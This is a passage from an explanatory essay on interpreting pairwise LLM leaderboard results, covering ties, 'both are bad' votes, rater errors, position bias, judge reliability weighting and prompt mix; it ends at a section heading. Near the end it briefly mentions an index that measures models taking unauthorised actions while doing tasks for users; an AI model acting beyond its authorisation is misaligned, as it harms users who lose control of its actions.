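In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues tested whether rating systems work better if they ignore draws. A rating system such as Elo updates two models' scores after each vote, and a draw moves the scores towards each other. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current scores before updating them. The system predicted a draw when the two models' expected chances of winning were close enough. They then repeated this without updating the scores after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

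Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and dataset. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a successor to Elo that tracks uncertainty) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching Xbox players). Skipping the same number of votes at random gave no improvement, so having fewer updates doesn't explain the gain. Tang and colleagues also varied how readily the systems predicted a draw, and ignoring draw updates gave better results throughout, so the systems didn't simply get better at predicting wins at the expense of draws.

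These gains are small. On the web-search votes, Bradley-Terry accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, and always guessing "draw" would have been right 30% to 40% of the time. The experiment also tests how rating systems use draws, which is slightly different from testing what causes them. In Davidson's model, draws are more common between closely matched language models, yet counting a draw as half a win still underestimates the gap between them. A rating system might therefore do better by ignoring draws even if draws were related to closeness.

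In the second experiment, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 of the text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely for prompts with a subjectivity of 0 (highly objective). If 35% of other votes are draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. The other ratings made no significant difference, except that draws were less common on the most subjective prompts.

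Easy, factual prompts plausibly produce more ties, but this experiment can't establish that ease is the cause. A language model labeled which prompts were easy, and users may not find the same ones easy. People who type simple prompts may also differ from other users. Someone trying out the site with "hello" has little reason to compare two greetings closely, and may choose a tie to finish quickly.

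Tang and colleagues then checked all 106,000 text votes for a link between draws and the gap in the models' ratings, and found almost none. The risk ratio for a draw stayed near 1 in the 90% of comparisons with the smallest gaps and was still 0.89 to 0.96 in the 10% with the largest. They take this as further evidence that draws depend on the prompt.

That result is weaker evidence against the threshold models than it appears. In the table above, a 100-point gap lowers the tie probability only to 93% of its value for equally rated models under Rao-Kupper, and to 97% under Davidson. A 200-point gap lowers it to 75% and 90%. If most of the rated pairs were within 100 points of each other, the standard models would also predict an almost flat line with a slight drop at the end. Errors in the ratings would flatten it further.

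*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared pairs of models instead of individual votes and found that pairs with smaller margins of preference tended to tie more often. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of at most 0.1.

The two findings are compatible. Averaging over hundreds of votes removes much of the variation between prompts and raters, including the tendency of some people to call more ties than others, and makes the effect of closeness easier to see. In a single vote, the prompt may matter more. The studies may also have counted different things, since a draw rate of 30% to 40% is roughly the combined share of ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes. If Tang and colleagues combined the two, their draws include many cases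 in which both models failed, which are probably more common on hard prompts.

The main risk in interpreting a 50% result with many ties is that the prompts were too easy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 votes are ties, all on greetings and simple factual questions. Only the other 100 votes can then provide much information about the models' abilities. A simple check is to compare A with a model known to be much weaker, using the same prompts. If they also tie nine times in ten, the ties are poor evidence that A and B are equally capable.

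### When both answers are bad

A tie is a judgment about the difference between two answers, not about how good they are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats a "both are bad" vote as a separate threshold, meaning that neither answer was good enough for the voter. In its data, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

A voter can find both answers unacceptable and still prefer one, and pressing "both are bad" hides that preference. Voters' standards can also change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in "both are bad" votes. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface, it attributes the rest of the rise to the voters.

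Merging ties with "both bad" votes can hide a large difference. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, an account of its leaderboard for building web pages, reports that 7.8% of votes there were ties and 18% were "both bad", compared with 16% for each on the main Chatbot Arena. The combined shares, about 26% and 32%, differ only modestly, but voters on the web-programming site chose ties about half as often and rejected both answers slightly more often. LMArena attributes many of the rejections to code that failed to run, for instance because a model had used a software library that didn't exist.

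The rejection rate also depends on the instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences for training models, lets annotators choose "neither response is valid" only when both answers score 1 or 2 for helpfulness and are so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. If the answers are merely flawed, annotators must choose one. Arena's users have no such rule, so they might reject 15% of pairs where annotators following these guidelines would reject 5%, even if the answers were of similar quality.

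Researchers disagree about how to count votes that rate both responses as bad, even when they use the same Arena data. Stanford AIMS Lab gives both models zero, as if each had lost. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes these votes and counts ordinary ties as half a win. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a separate system for comparing AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" as its own label but counts it as a tie in the ratings, on the grounds that it expresses no preference. Others, such as *Model Rankings*, a leaderboard from the German research institute MPI-SWS, count only votes that pick a winner.

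The next table applies these methods to 100 invented votes: 30 for A, 20 for B, 25 ties and 25 "both are bad".

| Method | A's score | B's score | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win for ties and "both are bad" | 55.0% | 45.0% | *CoArena* |
| Half a win for ties, "both are bad" excluded | 56.7% | 43.3% | *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* |
| Decisive votes only | 60.0% | 40.0% | MPI-SWS |
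| Half a win for ties, zero for "both are bad" | 42.5% | 32.5% | Stanford AIMS Lab |

The last method is the only one that keeps any information about quality. The two scores add up to 75%, and the missing 25% is the share of votes that rejected both answers. But 50% no longer means an even result. Two equally preferred models would each score 40% if voters rejected both answers a fifth of the time, and someone who saw only one score might conclude that the model was losing.

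LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists four possible outcomes for each vote: model A, model B, tie and both bad. The ranking, however, probably still counts "both are bad" as an ordinary tie. Ameli and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues gave ties half credit in 2024. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, users complained that the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons had the same effect. One suggested treating "both are bad" as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI, whose score would appear on the leaderboard for comparison. More recently, LMArena published an example of its ranking program that passes all four outcomes to the Bradley-Terry model without first removing any. Arena's changelog lists no change to how either button is treated between July 2025 and October 2026.

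A vote without a winner also affects the next comparison in the same conversation. According to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, when a user picks a winner and continues, both newly drawn models receive the winning answer as conversation history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen, so the two models start from different conversations, and one may have a worse answer in its history. About 30% of the votes in that dataset followed an earlier vote in the same conversation.

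The battles that Arena creates from one-model chats have no ties. Users can skip the vote, but Arena discards the skips, so every vote it counts from these battles has a winner. The leaderboard therefore combines votes that include ties with votes that don't. Suppose A gets 300 wins, 500 ties and 200 losses in ordinary battles, for a half-credit win rate of 55%. If another 1,000 votes come from converted chats and split 600 to 400, the combined rate is 57.5%, although users' preferences are the same in both groups. An even pair would stay at 50%, but adding an equal number of votes from converted chats would halve its recorded share of ties, and users would appear more divided between the two models.

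## Indifferent raters and mistaken votes

When raters have to name a winner, those who see no difference between two answers still pick one, and the tally doesn't show which votes were guesses. A tie button solves only part of the problem. Consumer researchers have given people two samples of the same product and asked which they preferred, and most people named one even though they could answer "no preference".

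### Preferences between identical products

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave pairs of identical samples to more than 2,000 people. Most of the experiments used potato crisps and an answer sheet with a "no preference" option. About 30% of people chose that option, and the other 70% said they preferred one portion to another portion of the same crisps. The option's position on the sheet (first, second or third) made no significant difference, so people weren't just missing it at the bottom.

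Earlier research had reported that 40% of people preferred one of two identical samples, 40% preferred the other and 20% expressed no preference. Jeon and colleagues didn't always find that split, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that a majority of consumers stated a preference between identical samples of other foods, including crisps, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies.

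Some of these preferences may be real, since two crisps from one bag can differ in salt or shape. But the share of "no preference" answers depends heavily on how the researchers ask. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, the combined share rose to as much as 60%. The share also rose when they inferred preferences from people's ratings of how much they liked each sample. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the effect to "hidden demand characteristics", cues in a test about what answer the tester expects. Someone who gets two cups of juice and the question "Which do you prefer?" may well assume there is a difference to find.

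The share of "no preference" answers also varies between countries. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, asked 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people to compare pairs of grapefruit juices. In half the pairs, the two juices were identical. For those pairs, 24% of the Americans and 9% of the Japanese answered "no preference". In the threshold model of ties, the Japanese participants had a lower threshold for reporting a difference. Two groups of raters who judge answers equally well could therefore produce very different tie rates for the same two language models.

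Having no preference is also different from being unable to tell two things apart. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues tested 90 consumers on crisps and fruit drinks. Some people who could distinguish the samples answered "no preference", as did some who couldn't. Similarly, a rater may notice that only one chatbot uses bullet points but have no preference between them.

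### The identicality norm

If 70% of people state a preference between identical crisps, then 70% stating a preference between two recipes is weak evidence that anyone noticed a difference. The 70% for identical crisps is an example of an identicality norm, which Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) define in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* as the expected share of stated preferences for identical samples within a product category.

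The norm can help to explain an even result. Suppose 200 people would divide 70–60–70 between identical samples, with the 60 having no preference. A test of two real products gives 84 votes for A, 84 for B and 32 for neither. The usual way to compare these counts with the norm is a chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between observed counts $O$ and expected counts $E$:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=\frac{14^2}{70}+\frac{28^2}{60}+\frac{14^2}{70}\approx 18.7$$

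Anything above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. More people stated a preference than would have for identical products, so some probably noticed a difference. Since the votes still split evenly, those people seem to disagree about which product is better. Christensen and colleagues point out that this comparison can reveal groups with different tastes even if each person takes the test only once.

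The conclusion depends on the norm. If the tasters were Japanese and the norm was 9% "no preference", the 32 people (16%) with no preference would be more than expected, and the test would no longer suggest opposing tastes. The norm should therefore come from people similar to the tasters, using the same answer sheet.

The norm should also come from a large sample. Christensen and colleagues found that an earlier test based on the norm produced too many false positives unless the sample behind the norm was very large. This happens because a norm estimated from people has its own sampling error, which the calculation above ignores. If the norm comes from as many people as the test, a false-positive rate that should be 5% becomes about 22%. With ten times as many people behind the norm, it is about 7%.

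Researchers have also used identical pairs to screen raters. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe removing everyone who picks a favourite from an identical pair instead of choosing "no preference". They note that this greatly reduces the sample, although asking about buying instead of liking can keep more people in. Screening this way may discard useful votes, since someone who picks a favourite between two identical cups of juice may still be able to tell good juice from bad.

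### A model compared with itself

The language-model equivalent of two identical crisps is the same text shown twice. A careful rater should call every such pair a tie, so anyone running a comparison could include a few to see how often raters pick a winner anyway.

When a model is compared with itself, its two answers to a prompt usually differ because models generate text partly at random, and a rater may have good reason to prefer one of them. The expected win rate is still exactly 50%, because both answers come from the same distribution, but the share of ties can be anything.

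Suppose two copies of the same model independently attempt a maths problem that the model solves 60% of the time, and raters check the answers. Both copies are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If raters treat two wrong answers as a tie, each copy wins 24% of comparisons and the other 52% are ties. Raters pick a winner in nearly half the comparisons, and when they do they always choose the correct answer, even though the two models are identical.

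An even result with few ties therefore doesn't prove that two models differ, because one model could get the same result against itself. The right baseline for the tie rate comes from running model A against itself and model B against itself, with the same prompts and raters. If A is better at code and B at prose, as in the first section's example, A against B might produce noticeably fewer ties than either model against itself. A significant drop in ties would suggest that the two models' answers differ from each other more than one model's answers normally do.

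A tie share that doesn't drop is harder to interpret. If A solves the maths problem 60% of the time and B solves it 50% of the time, A alone is right in 30% of comparisons and B alone in 20%. The other 50% are ties, almost the same as the 52% for A against itself, even though A is better than B. The tie share can reveal differences that cancel out in the win rate, but the win rate is the better guide to which model is stronger.

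Tie rates from LLM judges need their own baseline. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the GPT-5 judge called a tie in only 3.9% of 7,000 direct comparisons. A rate that low could be normal for the judge and therefore be weak evidence about the models. The benchmark behind that study includes two answers to each prompt from the same Llama model with the same instructions, and control pairs like these could supply the baseline.

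### How errors pull a win rate towards 50%

Indifferent raters have no preference to report. Other raters do have one but vote against it, because they read too fast, misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong button. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which the rater would prefer A after proper consideration, and let $e$ be the chance that a vote goes the wrong way. Leaving ties aside, A gets votes from two sources:

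- raters who prefer A and vote correctly, with probability $p(1-e)$;
- raters who prefer B and vote for A by mistake, with probability $(1-p)e$.

Adding the two gives the observed win rate:

$$W=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=e+(1-2e)p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows the effect more clearly:

$$W-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Errors multiply A's lead by $1-2e$. If the true preference is 50%, the measured rate is still 50%. The next table shows the measured rate when the true preference is 70%, and roughly how many votes are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

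| Error rate | Observed win rate | Votes needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 47 |
| 10% | 66% | 75 |
| 20% | 62% | 134 |
| 30% | 58% | 305 |
| 45% | 52% | 4,900 |
| 50% | 50% | impossible |

If errors are evenly spread, they hide a real preference completely only when the votes are no better than coin flips. An error rate of 20% is high, but it still leaves the preferred model clearly ahead. Errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain an exact 50% in a large test, unless almost all the raters voted without reading the answers. They explain a result near 50% in a small test much better. With 100 votes, a true preference of 70% and an error rate of 30%, the test will usually find no significant difference.

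The same formula covers raters who guess. If 40% of raters click at random, half of their votes go the wrong way, so the error rate is 20%. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a paper on blind product tests, warns that people who can't distinguish two products pull the result towards an even split. It estimates that measuring a preference to within 5 percentage points takes at least about 400 people, and that the number rises rapidly as fewer people can tell the products apart. This rise fits the formula, since the margin of error on $p$ is the margin on $W$ divided by $1-2e$. If half the raters guess, the same precision takes four times as many votes.

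Mistaken votes also make it easier to conclude wrongly that two models are equivalent. Suppose a buyer sets an equivalence margin of 5 points, and the votes provide convincing evidence that the win rate is between 45% and 55%. If 30% of votes are mistaken, the true preference rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. The test result is valid for the recorded votes, but the buyer wanted to know about the raters' actual preferences.

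The GPT-5 judge's direct comparisons agreed with the reference ratings 81.1% of the time, which is one indication of how large $e$ is in practice. If the reference ratings were perfect, $e$ would be about 19%, and a true preference of 70% would appear as 62%. But the reference ratings contain errors too, and 500 very easy pairs raised the agreement rate.

The judge's errors were far from evenly spread. On pairs where it had given both answers the same score when rating them separately, its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference ratings were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. This matters because uneven errors can do more than shrink a lead. Suppose A's answers are slightly better on 70% of prompts and much worse on the other 30%. With those two accuracy rates, A would win

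$$0.70\times0.663+0.30\times0.059\approx 48\%$$

of the votes. The judge misses many of A's small advantages and few of B's large ones, so a 70% preference becomes an almost even result with B slightly ahead. A buyer who cares about the size of the differences might not mind, but the vote count no longer shows how often A's answer was better.

### Estimating the error rate from repeated votes

One way to measure $e$ is to show raters the same two answers again, with the sides swapped, and count how often they change their minds. If each vote has the same chance of error and the two errors are independent, a rater switches when exactly one of the two votes is wrong. The share of switches $s$ and the error rate are then

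$$s=2e(1-e),\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2s}}{2}$$

If 32% of raters switch, the error rate is 20%. An observed win rate of 62% then corresponds to a true preference of $(0.62-0.20)/0.60$, or 70%. With 1,000 first votes, the margin of error is 3 points on the observed 62% and 5 points on the corrected 70%, even if $e$ is known exactly.

The correction depends on assumptions that may not hold. Raters who remember their first vote may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the estimated error rate too low. Indifferent raters switch about half the time, so the estimate includes switches that come from indifference rather than error. Preferences may also change with how the question is asked. Lam and colleagues found that even people who were consistent within one type of test gave inconsistent answers across types.

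Treating the error rate as constant can also make the correction too small. Suppose raters never make mistakes on half the pairs and guess on the other half, and that A has the better answer in 70% of both. A's observed win rate is 60%, and 25% of raters switch. The formula gives an error rate of about 15%, although the average is 25%, and corrects the win rate only to 64%. Estimating $e$ separately for easy and difficult pairs would help.

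*Measuring Simple Preferences* lists similar conditions for its repeated tests. Each person's chance of telling the products apart must stay the same from trial to trial, and people who can't tell them apart must choose at random. Everyone must also have a consistent preference, however weak, which excludes people who notice the difference but don't care about it.

Researchers need a second vote from the same person to tell whether raters disagree because of mistakes or because their tastes differ. Two people who share every preference but each vote wrongly 20% of the time will agree on 68% of votes, and two people who never make mistakes but have somewhat different tastes can also agree on 68%. This is why Quirk's, a marketing research magazine, recommends repeating the same unbranded pair later in an interview when a preference test comes out even. Few people will switch their choice if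 the even split comes from two groups with opposite tastes, but about half will if it comes from people who can't tell the products apart.

### Habits that favour one side

Some mistakes follow a pattern. A rater in a hurry may read the left-hand answer, find it acceptable and vote for it. Let $h$ be the share of votes that go to the left regardless of content, and suppose each model appears on the left half the time. The model on the left gets all of those votes, so A's win rates on the two sides are

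$$W_{\text{left}}=h+(1-h)p,\qquad W_{\text{right}}=(1-h)p$$

and the overall rate is the average of the two, $h/2+(1-h)p$. This is the same as an error rate of $h/2$. With a true preference of 70% and 40% of votes going automatically to the left, A wins 82% of votes on the left, 42% on the right and 62% overall. Random placement prevents the habit from favouring either model, but the habit still pulls the result towards 50%.

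Unlike random errors, a position habit can be measured without repeated votes. The difference between the win rates on the two sides, 82% minus 42%, gives $h$ = 40%, and dividing the right-hand win rate of 42% by $1-h$ recovers the 70%. This assumes that the habit applies to all votes equally. If raters fall back on it only when the answers are close, the calculation is approximate.

Position habits don't appear in every test. Hasegawa and colleagues looked for a tendency to choose the first juice and found no clear sign of one, possibly because of how they ran the experiment. They still recommend balancing the order, since other researchers have reported such effects.

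Arena found a left-hand bias in the votes from converted chats, which it began counting in May 2026. These votes interrupt a conversation with a single model, so one plausible reason is that people click on the first acceptable answer in order to carry on. Arena added a term for the bias to its Bradley-Terry fit for text, images, search and documents. In simplified form, the fit becomes

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=u_A-u_B\pm\beta$$

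with a plus sign when A is on the left and a minus sign when it is on the right. The fitting procedure estimates $\beta$ along with the scores. Arena doesn't give its size. For illustration, a bias strong enough to give the left-hand answer 73% of the votes between two equal models ($\beta=1$) would turn a true preference of 70% into 66%. The correction applies to the scores, so a raw win rate calculated from the same votes would still include the bias.

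Arena also found that a model did better in converted chats when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Swapping sides doesn't remove this effect. Suppose models A and B are equal, the effect raises a win rate from 50% to 55%, and A's company supplied the earlier turns in 40% of votes and B's company in 10%. A would win 51.5% overall. The effect could also give a slightly weaker model an even result. Arena corrects for it with a second term, but some of the advantage may be real if a model is better at continuing text from a closely related model.

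LLM judges often have position habits too, and the usual remedy is to ask about each pair twice, once in each order. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the two results. If $p_{AB}$ is the judge's probability of choosing A when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ is its probability of choosing B when B comes first, the corrected probability for A is

$$p'_{AB}=\tfrac12\big(p_{AB}+1-p_{BA}\big)$$

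For a judge that always chooses the first answer, both probabilities are 1, so the corrected probability is exactly one half, whatever the answers contain. The table compares this judge with two others, each judging 1,000 prompts in both orders.

| Judge | A both times | B both times | First answer both times | Second answer both times | A's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
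| Always prefers the better answer (A on half the prompts) | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.1 points |
| Flips a coin | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 2.2 points |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A judge that always picks the first answer, and sees every pair in both orders, gives each prompt an average score of exactly one half. The scores don't vary, so the estimated margin of error is zero, and the judge would pass any two models as equivalent even though its verdicts ignore the quality of their answers. Evaluators who judge in both orders should therefore publish how often the verdict changed, and whether the changes favoured the first answer or the second. Changes that mostly favour one position indicate a habit, while an even split looks more like guessing.

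### Estimating which judges are reliable

If some judges are better than others, giving all of them equal weight lets the bad ones dilute the result. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

$$P(\text{judge }k\text{ prefers }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(u_A-u_B)}}$$

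When $\gamma_k$ is 1 for every judge, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A judge with a sensitivity near zero votes almost at random, so the fit gives its votes little weight. The method estimates the sensitivities and the model scores together from the votes alone, without any correct answers.

Among eight LLM judges, estimated sensitivity ranged from 0.046 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.511 for a version of Kimi K2. If a judge with a sensitivity of 1 would prefer A 70% of the time, the Kimi judge would prefer it about 95% of the time and the DeepSeek judge about 51%. A buyer who used only the DeepSeek judge would conclude that the two models were about evenly matched.

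Xu and colleagues then compared the ranking from this group with one from their full set of votes. Allowing for the judges' sensitivities raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. The test favours their method somewhat, because they also used it to produce the reference ranking. A more independent test used ten LLM judges on 20 models from an early Arena dataset. The correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.970 when the judges were weighted equally and 0.996 with the new method.

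In that dataset, the scores imply that GPT-4 would win about 46% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude-v1 if all judges are weighted equally. Using estimated judge sensitivities raises this to 50.1% for a judge of average sensitivity and moves GPT-4 from third place to first. Xu and colleagues treat the new ranking as a correction, since most people considered GPT-4 the best model at the time. But its lead over Claude-v1 is only 0.003 on a scale where each score has a margin of error of about 0.21, so the two are better described as too close to separate.

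An even pair can't show which judges are reliable. When $u_A=u_B$, the formula gives 50% for every value of $\gamma_k$, so a perfect judge and a random one are each as likely to pick A as B. Xu and colleagues have to assume that at least two models in the comparison differ. Someone with only 1,000 evenly split votes between A and B needs other pairs, with known differences, to test the judges. Those pairs shouldn't be too easy, because the GPT-5 judge was nearly perfect at rejecting deliberately unhelpful answers but was right only two times in three on some close pairs.

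Qian and colleagues use a similar method, but replace each judge's final choice with the probability it gave to each option. They calculate these probabilities from the scores a language model assigns to possible next words, which are available for open models but not for closed ones. They tested the method with eight small open models judging summaries of news articles, and compared the resulting rankings with human scores. The average rank correlation rose slightly, from 0.494 when judges were weighted equally to 0.505 when they were weighted by estimated reliability. The reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with human scores, though this is uncertain with only eight judges.

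The estimates correlated even more strongly, at about 0.90, with internal consistency, meaning how rarely a judge prefers A to B, B to C and then C to A. Consistency is useful evidence, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues give the example of a majority of judges who are each consistent but all prefer longer answers. The method would treat their consistency as a sign of reliability, and more votes from the same judges would not reveal the problem.

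### Raters who can't see the difference

Raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer can also be consistently wrong. A person who can't read code may choose between two programs by how clearly each model explains itself. If asked again a week later, they will probably make the same choice for the same reason. Repeated votes would then give an error rate near zero, even though the votes are very weak evidence of whether the programs work.

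*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a subtle, fatal bug. An expert has a 62% chance of preferring A, and each of two general-purpose judges has a 15% chance. Pooling the three judges' votes gives A a win rate of about 31%, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion, that B is better, look more certain.

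With a different mix of judges, the same question produces an even result. If three quarters of the votes came from experts and one quarter from generalists, A would win about 50%. Even a small minority of experts can be enough if they have a strong preference. Suppose 20% of raters can check a medical answer and prefer A 90% of the time, while the other 80% can't and prefer B's friendlier tone 60% of the time:

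$$0.20\times0.90+0.80\times0.40=0.50$$

These raters aren't guessing, so their votes can push the result past 50% in either direction, whereas the evenly spread errors described earlier can only shrink a lead. If 70% of the non-experts voted for the friendlier tone, A would lose with 42% of the votes even though the experts clearly prefer it.

A single sensitivity for each judge can't describe this situation, because the generalists in the coding example respond strongly to the answers and simply respond to other features. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second term to the formula. In their model, the log-odds that judge $k$ prefers A are

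$$\gamma_k(\mu_A-\mu_B)+U_k\cdot(V_A-V_B)$$

Here $\mu$ is an answer's score in the judges' consensus, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly judge $k$ follows that consensus. In the second term, which describes systematic disagreement, $V$ represents features of each answer that divide the judges, and $U_k$ represents how judge $k$ responds to them. The method infers both from the votes, so nobody has to label the features in advance. Yu and colleagues report that on four real datasets it predicted unseen votes better than simpler models, including votes on closely matched pairs.

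The model can be used to detect that one judge disagrees with the other two, but not to determine which of them knows how to program. In the coding example, its consensus still ranks the buggy answer first because two of the three judges prefer it. Deciding whose votes should count requires information other than the votes, such as the raters' qualifications or the result of running the code.

Whether the generalists' votes are mistakes depends on what the buyer wants to know. For a chatbot that writes birthday messages, ordinary users' preferences are what matter, and an expert's opinion may be irrelevant. For one that writes code or explains drug doses, most users would presumably change their vote if someone pointed out an error in the answer they chose. A 50% result from people who couldn't have spotted such errors measures how much they like the presentation, and the buyer would learn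 more from 50 votes by people who can check the answers.

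## Strengths that cancel across prompts and qualities

Even careful raters can produce a 50% win rate for two very different models. Model A may win most of the coding prompts and lose most of the writing prompts. It may win by a little and lose by a lot, or its answers may be more accurate than Model B's but harder to read.

### The mix of prompts

Sort the prompts into categories, and let $w_c$ be the share of prompts in category $c$ and $W_c$ be A's win rate on them. The overall win rate is a weighted sum:

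$$W=\sum_c w_c W_c$$

In the earlier split by task, A wins 80% of the votes on code and 20% on prose, and each makes up half the prompts. If coding rises to 70% of the prompts, the same two models get

$$0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.20=0.62$$

A 50% win rate depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the two models. Someone who uses the same models for a different mix should expect a different result, even if the raters are also the same.

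Real prompt mixes vary at least this much. About a third of Arena's text votes concern software and IT. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that collects votes during ordinary chats, where only 12.4% of prompts are coding tasks. If everything else counted as writing, A would win 40% of votes with Arena's mix and 27% with Scale's. The comparison is rough because the two companies define their categories differently. Scale Labs also reports that lawyers mostly use models to draft and revise text, while scientists and engineers mostly use them to solve problems.

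Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give them a clear advantage overall.

A model's supporters could use the same effect on purpose. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding prompts chosen for their type, such as prompts in one language, can raise a model by up to 15 places.

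A buyer who knows their own mix of prompts can correct for the test's mix by using their own shares in the weighted sum. If the test had 500 votes on code and 500 on prose, the reweighted 62% has a margin of error of 2.7 points. The correction assumes the buyer's coding prompts resemble those in the test and the buyer's users would vote like the test's raters. It also requires enough votes in every category that matters to the buyer. If half of a company's prompts are SQL queries but SQL makes up 0.6% of the test, 1,000 votes will include about six on SQL, and the margin of error on the reweighted rate will be around 20 points.

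### Pairs that are close overall and apart within a category

Arena publishes separate leaderboards for categories such as creative writing, each based only on votes for prompts in that category. The table compares pairs of models that are nearly even overall. Scores are comparable only within a leaderboard, because most of the leading models score higher on the software one. "Or less" marks a model that ranked too low to appear among the leaders, so its exact score is unknown.

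| Pair | Overall scores | Scores in the category | First model's predicted win rate in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) and Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 and 1,502 | Creative writing: 1,529 and 1,492 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) and Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,502 and 1,501 | Creative writing: 1,529 and 1,491 or less | 55% or more |
| The same pair | 1,502 and 1,501 | Software and IT: 1,527 or less and 1,540 | 48% or less |
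| Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 | 1,460 and 1,465 | Expert prompts: 1,545 and 1,440 | 65% |

The first three rows come from the leaderboards Arena published on 20 and 22 November 2026. Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.7 are a real but mild example of the split by task, since Fable leads by at least 38 points in creative writing and Opus leads by at least 13 in software.

Category scores are less certain than overall scores because they use fewer votes. In March 2026, a model with 1,144 votes on Arena's creative-writing leaderboard had a margin of error of ±18 points. If two models have that margin, the gap between them has a margin of about ±25 points, so a 38-point lead would probably be real and a 13-point lead might not be. Anyone who searches hundreds of models for surprising pairs will also find some that are due only to chance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty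 Quantification* (2026) ranked models separately in ten categories of Arena prompts and found that many apparent differences were not statistically meaningful.

The last row, from LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, has by far the largest gap. It uses December 2025 data and a leaderboard limited to the hardest prompts from expert users. Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 are five points apart on general prompts and 105 on expert ones. The difficulty of the prompts probably explains some of this, since models that reason before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models scored 9 points lower. But the expert leaderboard also has different voters, who may have higher standards, and the two effects are hard to separate because the person who writes the prompt also votes.

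### Small wins and large losses

A vote records which answer was better, but not by how much. Suppose answers could be scored from 0 to 10. Model A always scores 3, while model B scores 0 or 10 with equal chance. A wins whenever B scores 0 and loses whenever B scores 10, so each model wins 50% of the votes, although B's average score is 5. The model with the lower average can even win more votes. If B scores 10 only 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, A wins 60% of the votes, but B's average of 4 is still higher than A's.

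The better choice depends on what happens after a bad answer. Someone who can recognise a useless answer and ask again is probably better off with B, which has a 75% chance of producing at least one 10 in two attempts. Someone who can't tell when an answer is useless, or who feeds the answers straight into another program, may be better off with the model that reliably scores 3.

Rare but serious failures barely affect a win rate. Suppose raters like A and B equally on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% B gives dangerous advice and loses every vote. A's win rate is then

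$$0.99\times0.50+0.01\times1.00=50.5\%$$

Detecting that half-point lead with 80% probability would take about 78,000 decisive votes. B could also cancel the lead by being slightly more pleasant to read, since winning 50.5% of the remaining votes would bring its total back to 50%. And if raters don't notice that the advice is dangerous, B may not lose those votes.

Checking the answers directly is much easier, because 1,000 of B's answers would contain about ten dangerous ones. Since October 2026, Arena's Alignment Index has separately measured some failures that occur when models carry out tasks for users, such as unauthorised actions and false attribution.

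### Accuracy against readability

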